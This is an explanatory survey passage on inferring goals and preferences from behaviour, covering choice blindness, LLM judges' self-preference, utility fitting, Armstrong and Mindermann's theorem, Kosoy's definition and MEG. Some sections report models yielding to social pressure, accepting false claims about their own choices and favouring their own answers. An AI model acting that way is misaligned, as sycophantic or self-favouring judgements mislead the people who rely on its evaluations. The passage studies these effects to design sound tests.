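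Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, consider whether people are wrong about what they chose or whether the swap changed their choice without their realising it. They argue that the second explanation is better for at least some of the experiments. If so, people report their current preference correctly, but the experiment created that preference moments earlier. Under either explanation, the report doesn't explain the original choice.

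Some people may be too polite to complain. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues swapped eight photographs per person on a computer screen, and 41 people reported 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't reported. Many said they thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. In a second experiment, with faces, 23 people picked out only 29% of the unreported swaps. Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about 65% of the swaps they didn't report. The estimate depends on a memory test, so it probably includes some guesses, but people's pupils also widened after unreported swaps.

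If a person notices a swap but says nothing and defends the wrong option anyway, their noticing doesn't help the observer. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found that this could affect the preference labels used to train language models. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and reported only 9% of 200 swaps.

### Does a language model have a preference to report?

Stated orderings are easiest to collect from language models, which can compare thousands of pairs of texts. But a model may have no preference until someone asks. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The transcript was identical in every run until the researchers asked for the choice, so the model was in the same state each time and had made no particular choice. Its answers varied across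 the ten options. Once a model had named an option, its later answers agreed with it about 99% of the time, and it gave reasons for having chosen it. Models could retain a choice that had been made, however, because when the researchers wrote a specific one into the context, the models gave it about 99.9% of the answer probability.

Wu tested whether models would defend a choice they hadn't made. Fifteen models each picked the better of two answers, and Wu then calmly told them that they had picked the other one. When their earlier reasoning was still visible, nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When the transcript showed only the choice, only four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept the claim. DeepSeek-R1 was an extreme case, with its rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%.

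Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu described the choice correctly but pressed the models to change it, the median model did so 91% of the time. An observer who reacts to a model's answers can therefore record their own opinion rather than the model's.

### Do models favour their own text?

A model that prefers its own text will rank its own policy above an altered version whatever its other values are. This bias is a serious problem because the observer is trying to infer those values from the ranking.

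*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) reports experiments in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compared their own news summaries with those of other models and people. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries 73.5% of the time. For every pair of models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries over the other's added up to more than 100%. If both models had judged by the same standard of quality, they would have picked the same summary each time, and the total would have been 100%. But the total could exceed 100% even if neither model recognised its own summaries, because each might have written and judged them according to its own taste.

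Two further experiments suggest that a model's ability to recognise its own writing affects how it ranks that writing. In the first, researchers trained models to recognise their own summaries, and the models then favoured those summaries more, roughly in proportion to how well they recognised them. In the second, on one of the two sets of news articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even when the label was false. Llama 2 showed no clear effect.

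Later studies looked at whether models favour their own answers because those answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions with checkable answers, comparing 11 judges with seven other models. Better problem-solvers were usually better judges. On maths problems that only one of the two models had solved, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time.

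These two figures are compatible because the model was rarely wrong. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 such problems, and chooses its own answer 95% of the time when it is right and 86% of the time when it is wrong. Its judgements look accurate, but learning that it chose its own answer raises the probability that it is right from 90% to only 91%.

A model may vote for its own wrong answer because it is bad at judging hard problems, not because it favours itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. The table shows how often some judges voted for their own inferior answers, and how much that rate exceeded their rate for other models' inferior answers.

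| Judge and task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62% | 19 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54% | 20 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 33% | −5 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | −18 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. GPT-4, one of the models in the 2024 study, judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than others'. However, another AI model decided which summaries were inferior, so its biases could have affected that result. Some larger models favoured themselves. Asking judges to reason before voting didn't reliably help, although Chen and colleagues had found that it did.

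*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also found no significant self-preference among ten judges after controlling for quality, but labels identifying whose work it was did bias them. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models tended to stick to their own earlier answer when they could see it. When the researchers told them that another model had written the answer, seeing it made no significant difference.

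### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

If a model's answers are consistent enough, we can summarise them with a utility function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this for 23 models, which chose between pairs drawn from 500 written descriptions of outcomes. It treats the utility of each outcome as varying around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, so that

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

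where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model picks A 84% of the time. Unlike Luce's rule, the formula lets some outcomes produce more erratic answers than others. The researchers found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

A later study, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities to seven newer models in four areas, including countries and public policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and area.

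Critics object that the answers depend on how the researcher asks. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, who found that measures of models' cultural values varied greatly with the format and wording of the questions. However, the preferences in *Utility Engineering* stayed coherent after translation into seven languages and after changes to wording, capitalisation and option labels. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) answers that these changes affect only the form of the question, and argues that deployment context also changes a model's preferences. Both sides could be right, since a model might have one coherent set of preferences as a medical assistant and another as a sales assistant.

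The order of the options can be a serious problem too. When Panickssery and colleagues reversed the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 changed its preference 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Averaging over both orders makes the comparison fairer, but can make preferences look weaker than they are. Suppose the difference in value between A and B is $d$, and coming first is worth an extra $b$. Under Luce's rule with $\beta = 1$,

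$$P(A \mid A \text{ first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d+b)}}, \qquad P(A \mid B \text{ first}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d-b)}}$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the model picks A 92% of the time when A comes first and 18% of the time when B comes first. The average is 55%, which suggests that $d$ is only about 0.2. Fitting both formulas together recovers the true value of 0.5.

A rule that always predicts the first option would be right 87% of the time in this example. For this reason, *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) includes an order term in its model of choices and compares the model's predictions with those based on order alone.

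Some inconsistency may come from having several sets of preferences, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes. For example, a model might rank three outcomes A–B–C, B–C–A or C–A–B, each a third of the time. It would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two thirds of the time. The best-fitting single utility function gives all three outcomes the same value, so an observer would conclude that the model is indifferent, even though it has a definite ranking each time.

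### Do models act on the preferences they state?

Utilities that predict a model's answers to new questions may still fail to predict what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* used its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports that the outcomes models preferred failed to work as incentives. A high utility for an outcome therefore doesn't show that a model will work towards it.

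*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) gave models everyday dilemmas, first without naming the values behind each action and then with the values spelled out. Larger models and those with more alignment training generally made more consistent decisions, although one Llama model was an exception. But the choices in both versions are hypothetical, so a model could give the same answer to both and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

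*Mind the Gap* found that the match between stated values and choices also depends on which questions allow neutral answers. An observer should therefore allow neutral answers both when asking about values and when asking for choices, or in neither case. Otherwise, a difference in the allowed answers may look like a difference in values.

### Designing a sound test

To learn how much a model values accuracy compared with friendliness when it answers customers' questions, an observer could compare its usual answers with versions that leave out a fact and versions that leave out a friendly remark. Altering the answers with random noise would work poorly, because it tends to produce garbled text that almost any judge would reject.

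The versions should also match in style and length. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies writing style as one factor in self-preference, and an answer with a missing fact is usually shorter. The observer could have a separate model rewrite all the answers in the same style, then check that no facts or friendly remarks have changed. Since answers of equal length can't show whether the model prefers short ones, testing for that requires a separate set of comparisons in which only the length changes.

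The observer should hide who wrote each answer and start a new conversation for every comparison, so that the model can't see its earlier choices. The model might still recognise its own writing. To check for this, the observer can make the same alterations to another model's answers. If the model prefers the original version 80% of the time for its own answers and 72% for the other model's, recognising its own writing can't explain the 72%, but the extra 8 points could be self-preference. The other model should come from a different family, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges also favour models related or similar to themselves.

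Each pair should appear in both orders, and the fitted utilities should predict new answers better than presentation order alone does. Some pairs should have a known answer, such as two versions that differ only in an arithmetic mistake. If the model can't find the mistake and rates the versions equally, that isn't evidence that it is indifferent to accuracy.

Finally, the observer should compare the stated ranking with what the model does. Suppose the ranking implies that a fact is worth three friendly remarks. The observer could give the model a strict word limit, without mentioning the experiment, and see what it leaves out. If it drops the facts and keeps the friendly remarks, the stated ranking doesn't describe the objective behind its behaviour. If the observer had only described the altered policies, the model might have misjudged what they would produce, like the overconfident robot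 in the previous section. That explanation is less likely when the model has seen the actual answers, so it may be judging answers by one standard and writing them by another.

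## Can behaviour alone settle what an agent values?

Suppose a model, when asked, ranks facts above friendly remarks, but drops the facts when space is short. It might value friendliness and have given an insincere ranking, or it might value facts and be bad at writing short answers. An observer couldn't tell which by watching more of the same behaviour, because they could count anything the model does as either a preference or a mistake.

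Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this problem as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model an agent as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skills, biases and bad habits. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$ looks for a pair $(p, R)$ that satisfies $p(R) = \pi$.

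Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and output $\pi$ regardless. For example, here are four explanations of a robot that always takes Elm Street:

| What the robot wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To take Elm Street | Perfectly |
| To avoid Elm Street | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | By following a fixed routine |
| To take the main road | Well, apart from a steering fault |

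At least three explanations fit any policy $\pi$. Let $R_\pi$ be a reward of 1 for taking the policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action. The agent could be maximising $R_\pi$, minimising $-R_\pi$, or following a routine with a reward of zero everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann call these explanations *degenerate*.

Watching the agent in new environments can resolve some of the ambiguities discussed earlier, such as the one caused by shaping, but not necessarily this one, because a robot with a faulty planner may have the same fault in every city.

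The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever an assistant does, the assistant's loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function. The assistant can't rule out that reward function without an assumption about the planner.

### Does simplicity pick the right explanation?

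Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits their data, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, written $K$, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. A simplicity prior gives an explanation of $n$ bits a probability proportional to $2^{-n}$, so each extra bit halves the probability.

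Suppose the shortest program for the robot's policy has 10,000 bits. Any planner and reward that explain the policy become a program for it when we add an instruction to run the planner on the reward. If that instruction takes 20 bits, no explanation can be shorter than 9,980 bits. A degenerate explanation consists of the policy and a short instruction, such as "give 1 point for doing what this policy does". If this instruction also takes 20 bits, the degenerate explanation has 10,020 bits, at most 40 more than the shortest possible explanation.

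If a planner and a reward explain the policy, the opposite planner and the opposite reward also explain it, and this second explanation is nearly the same length as the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than the degenerate ones. People disagree about what counts as a mistake. Cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals assess their own values differently when a survey's questions are reordered. A full explanation of someone's behaviour would have to settle these disagreements, which takes information that the policy doesn't contain. If that brings the total to 10,300 bits, the simplicity prior makes each degenerate explanation $2^{280}$ times as probable as the reasonable one.

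Other definitions of simplicity don't solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of the reward still permits the zero reward, and limiting the complexity of the planner still permits one that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an explanation could meet this requirement by using one degenerate pair in half of the states and another in the rest.

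However, the argument treats a difference of a few bits as negligible. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published, one reviewer of a draft objected that the paper set no upper limit on such constants. The reviewer also thought the paper had not justified its assumption that the reasonable explanation is complex, but accepted the authors' later defence of it. The constants matter because, under a simplicity prior, a 20-bit difference means odds of about a million to one. For a chess program made of a search procedure and a goal, the intended explanation could be 20 bits shorter than the degenerate ones, and the prior would then strongly favour it. The argument's conclusion is more convincing for people, whose biases have no known short description.

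More data can't change the starting odds between the two explanations. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by one of the paper's authors, compares this to having two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory. But an assistant choosing between helping the robot reach Elm Street and helping it stay away can't treat the two explanations as interchangeable.

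### What a policy ordering adds

The statement that the robot's usual policy is better than a noisy version rules out two of the three degenerate explanations. If the robot wanted to avoid doing what it does, the noisy policy would be better for it, and if it wanted nothing, neither policy would be better.

The third explanation passes every test. Suppose the robot has four moves and never stops, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Under $R_\pi$, its own policy has a return of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. With noise level $\varepsilon$, it makes its usual move with probability $1 - 0.75\varepsilon$, so the return is $10(1 - 0.75\varepsilon)$, or 9.25 at 10% noise. Changing its action in a single state also lowers the return if the robot ever reaches that state. Comparisons with altered policies therefore can't rule out that the robot's only goal is to behave as it does.

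The orderings don't come from behaviour alone either. An observer who assumes that noise makes the robot worse off is making a *normative assumption*, which is an assumption about how values produce behaviour, and the behaviour can't confirm it. The observer could instead infer the ordering from the robot's choice to leave its random-turn mode off, but that choice is part of its policy, and a robot that always picks the worst option would leave the mode off too. The same is true of what the robot says when someone asks it.

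People routinely judge what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, and suggest looking for a minimal set of them. The assumption that random turns make this robot worse off is modest, since it allows the robot to have many faults. But it can be false, as explained in the earlier section on suboptimal agents.

### Kosoy's definition of a goal

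Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposes that we attribute a goal to an agent only if achieving it as well as the agent does is much harder than describing it. Her definition says that a policy $\pi$ has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least $g$ if there are a utility function $U$ and beliefs $\zeta$ such that, for every policy $\pi'$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\zeta[U \mid \pi'] \geq \mathbb{E}_\zeta[U \mid \pi] \;\implies\; C(\pi') \geq C(U) + D_{\text{KL}}(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) + g$$

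The left side selects the policies that do at least as well as the agent's, judged by $U$ and $\zeta$. The right side requires all of them to be complex. $C(\pi')$ and $C(U)$ are the complexities of the policy and the utility function. $\zeta_0$ is a default set of beliefs that assigns higher probability to simpler environments. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the agent's beliefs depart from $\zeta_0$, so a robot's knowledge of a particular city increases it.

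Kosoy measures a program's complexity as its length plus the logarithm of its computing time, so searching through all strings of $n$ bits adds about as much complexity as storing $n$ bits. A program that tries every plan and picks the best is therefore complex, even though it is short. Kosoy first thought that the definition needed computing time, but later concluded that a version based on program length alone also works, because no program can fully compute the default beliefs that the definition uses.

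Suppose the goal of delivering parcels takes 12 bits to describe and the robot's map takes 288. Of the programs that deliver as well as the robot, the one with the lowest combined score for length and computing time contains the goal, the map and a 100-bit search procedure, and its computing time adds 400. Its total score is 800, so subtracting the goal and the map leaves $g = 800 - 12 - 288 = 500$ for the work of planning.

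The degenerate explanations score close to zero or below. A utility function that rewards acting exactly like the robot has to contain the robot's policy, so it is about as complex as the policy itself. If the robot is trying not to deliver, a program that stands still does at least as well and is extremely simple. If the robot wants nothing, every program does equally well.

This excludes the degenerate explanations, but it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. They could describe the same robot as wanting its parcels to be late and always acting in the worst way to achieve that. Kosoy's definition rules out that description because it treats what an agent achieves skilfully as what it wants. This is also a normative assumption, though a plausible one for a competent agent. If a steering fault always takes the robot down Elm Street, the definition may give little weight to the robot's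 wish to take the main road.

### The goal of acting exactly like this agent

A related formula by Kosoy gives each utility function a probability:

$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{P_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big(U(\pi') \geq U(\pi)\big)}$$

The numerator is larger for simpler goals. The denominator is the share of policies, drawn at random from a distribution $\xi$, that do at least as well as the agent. Few policies match an agent that is good at something difficult, so the denominator is small and the probability is higher.

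Suppose the robot makes 10 moves with four options each, which gives $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences, all equally likely under $\xi$. Only 64 of them deliver the parcel, and the robot follows one of these. If we consider four goals, the formula gives:

| Goal | Length in bits | Share that does at least as well | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 12 | 1/16,384 | 4 | 91.4% |
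| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 5.7% |
| Make exactly these moves | 23 | 1/1,048,576 | 0.125 | 2.9% |
| Avoid delivering | 13 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.003% |

One objection to the formula is that the goal of making exactly the observed moves should get the most weight if the robot is observed for long enough. According to the objection, each extra move adds one symbol to the goal's description, which halves the numerator, but it also divides the share of matching policies by four, so the weight doubles with every move.

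But specifying one of four moves takes two bits, and specifying one of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$. Each further move therefore divides both the numerator and the denominator by $N$, and the weight stays the same. In the table, the moves take 20 bits and the instruction to copy them takes 3, so the weight is $2^{-3}$.

The objection succeeds, however, when the behaviour is compressible, and the behaviour of any agent that runs a finite program eventually is. Suppose a 10,000-bit program chooses all the robot's moves, and the robot delivers on every trip. Once the record of its moves is longer than the program, "do what this program does" is the shorter description, and it needs no extra bits to cover another trip. Each trip then multiplies the weight of copying by $2^{20}$ and the weight of delivery by only $2^{14}$. Copying starts with far less weight because the program is long, but it overtakes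 delivery on trip 1,666.

Replacing the uniform distribution over policies with a simplicity prior fixes this. A random draw then produces the robot's own program with a probability of about $2^{-10{,}000}$, however many trips it makes. This offsets the bits needed to describe the program in the goal, so the weight of copying stays near $2^{-3}$. If the shortest program that always delivers is 800 bits long, as before, the weight of delivery is about $2^{800-12} = 2^{788}$. The exponent is Kosoy's $g$ before we subtract the description length of the map.

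If an agent's behaviour serves two goals equally well, a simplicity prior favours the one with the shorter description, whether or not the agent values it more. Suppose people's behaviour equally promotes pleasant brain states and a richer kind of happiness that they would endorse after reflection. If the first goal takes 200 bits to describe and the second 260, the formula favours pleasant brain states by $2^{60}$ to 1. Kolmogorov complexity also can't be computed in general, so any practical version of the formula would have to estimate it.

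Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals and beliefs. In the formal version, if two explanations both give a policy a high enough $g$, then acting optimally on one comes within any chosen margin of the best result under the other. This would be enough for an assistant that only needs to act well on the agent's behalf, though it wouldn't identify a unique utility function, since different functions can recommend the same behaviour. Kosoy has since said she thinks the formal statement is false, though a different version might work. She also suspects an agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous whenever $g$ is finite.

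### Scoring a policy by its rank

The denominator in Kosoy's formula resembles an older measure. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, which studies systems of many learning programs, defines a program's "intelligence" as the fraction of alternatives that would have done no better. In terms of policies, this is

$$N_U(\pi) = \sum_{\pi'} \mu(\pi')\, \mathbb{1}\big[U(\pi) \geq U(\pi')\big]$$

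where $\mu$ gives the weight of each alternative. The measure uses only the order of the policies, so stretching the utility function doesn't change it. Like a policy ordering, it compares what an agent did with what it could have done.

Ties count in the agent's favour here, so wanting nothing gets a perfect score. Wolpert (2003) notes in *Theory of Collective Intelligence* that ties can instead count against the agent. The robot then scores 99.994% for delivering, zero for wanting nothing, and 99.9999% for making exactly these moves. Without a penalty for complicated goals, the highest score therefore goes to a goal that only copies the robot's behaviour.

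An agent can also reach a high percentile by luck. Wolpert proves that if an agent picks its behaviour at random from the same distribution as the alternatives, its percentile is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, whatever the utility function, provided there are no ties. An observer who tries 1,000 utility functions on such an agent should expect it to score above 95% on about 50 of them. Wolpert accepts this because the measure is meant to describe performance, and a lucky agent did perform well. But this makes the measure a poor guide to what the agent was trying to do.

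The score also depends on the alternatives. Almost any sensible route beats most random sequences of moves, so a high percentile against them shows very little. *A Predictive Theory of Games* mentions a variant that gives better alternatives more weight, which would make the test harder to pass by accident.

### Is it an agent at all?

A system may not have a goal to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that we treat something as having beliefs and desires when this helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It gives two kinds of model a starting probability of 50% each, then compares how well they predict a system's behaviour: *devices*, which map inputs directly to outputs, and *agents*, which pursue a goal.

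Their test case is a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. A device chooses its move from its last move and whatever is in front of it. An agent heads for one of the balloons and makes mistakes at an unknown rate. Suppose the triangle moves right ten times, straight to the red balloon, and the other balloons are all behind it. Averaged over all error rates, an agent that wants the red balloon does this with probability 1/11, and there are four possible goals, so the agent model gives a probability of 1/44, or 2.3%. If all ten moves happen in the same situation, the device model gives

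$$\frac{3!\;10!}{13!} = 0.35\%$$

The probability that the triangle is an agent therefore rises from 50% to 87%.

Now suppose that the triangle follows the walls round a room, making ten moves along each side. A device can do this with a few simple rules, but an agent heading for any given balloon would be moving away from it about half the time. If two of the four moves are equally good at every step, one lap makes the device model about ten trillion times more likely than the agent model. In Orseau and colleagues' own experiments, the method likewise classed going in circles as device-like and going straight to a target as agent-like.

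The treatment of computing time also affects this comparison. If long computations carry no penalty, a device can include a short program that simulates any agent, so the device explanation is never much longer than the agent explanation. If the comparison penalises devices for computing time but doesn't penalise agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of an agent's goal.

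The experiment includes only four possible goals, and "act exactly like this triangle" is not one of them. An 87% probability of being an agent is therefore the probability that the triangle wants one of these balloons, rather than being one of the listed devices. A triangle that wanted to reach an unmarked corner could be classified as a device.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett's idea, but they measure how strongly a policy appears to pursue a goal. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares the predictions of an agent that follows a form of Luce's rule with those of random choice:

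$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the policy of an agent that pursues $U$ with consistency $\beta$. For example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese is on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, then so does the policy with the best-fitting $\beta$. The average log probability of the mouse's choices under that policy is −0.50, compared with −0.69 under random choice, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

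A mouse that always *avoids* the cheese also scores 0.69, because $\beta$ can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random. Like a policy ordering, this would be an assumption about which direction counts as success.

For the delivery robot with 10 moves, the three approaches give:

| Goal | Percentile, ties counted against | MEG | Kosoy's formula, uniform distribution |
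|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 99.994% | 9.7 | 91.4% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 5.7% |
| Make exactly these moves | 99.9999% | 13.9 | 2.9% |
| Avoid delivering | 0% | 9.7 | 0.003% |

The MEG score for delivery is the natural logarithm of 16,384, since one sequence in 16,384 delivers the parcel. In this example, MEG measures the same rarity as Kosoy's denominator but doesn't penalise the complexity of the goal. MacDermott and colleagues instead avoid the copying goal by considering only goals about outcomes, such as the robot's location. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very informative, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions.

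"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind sometimes blows the agent towards a cliff. The agent gets 10 points in a goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. The paper makes the task easier by lengthening the goal region, and calculates MEG for the optimal policy at each length. It also trains a neural network to find the reward function with the highest MEG.

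| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it, so the score for the true reward mostly fell, although it rose slightly at the end. In the first row, the network found a reward that scored lower than the true one, so its search can miss the maximum.

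In the other rows, a reward for only the nearest goal squares scored highest, above the true reward. The optimal policy always went to those squares, so this reward predicted its behaviour better. An observer who chose the reward with the highest MEG would conclude that the agent doesn't care about the other goal squares. They could then wrongly predict that it would give up if something blocked the nearest ones.

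Random mistakes also made the true reward hard to identify. When the agent acted at random 10% of the time, MEG was only 2.4 for the true reward but 26.1 for the best reward found. A likely reason is that an agent following Luce's rule would hardly ever step off a cliff, whereas random mistakes are just as common near the edge as elsewhere. With 50% random actions, the scores fell to 0.2 and 2.9.

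MEG can't reliably distinguish an agent's ultimate goals from the things it wants only as means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions affect one variable only through another, its score for the intermediate one is at least as high. For example, if the robot can affect the customer's mood only through the delivery time, it will seem at least as interested in the delivery time as in the mood. An observer could learn more by changing how delivery time affects mood, for instance by having the robot deliver to a customer who prefers parcels to arrive late.

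### Looking inside the agent

MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining how a system works could be a more reliable way to identify its goals than watching what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of how this might work. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. She can fold or call, and calling wins unless Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls.

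Alice may want to win money and have judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Her reasoning would show the difference. In the first case, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below 50%.

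Reading such a program settles the question only if its labels are accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else. If Alice were human, we would first have to work out which activity in her brain represents the cards, which represents Bob, and which represents winning.
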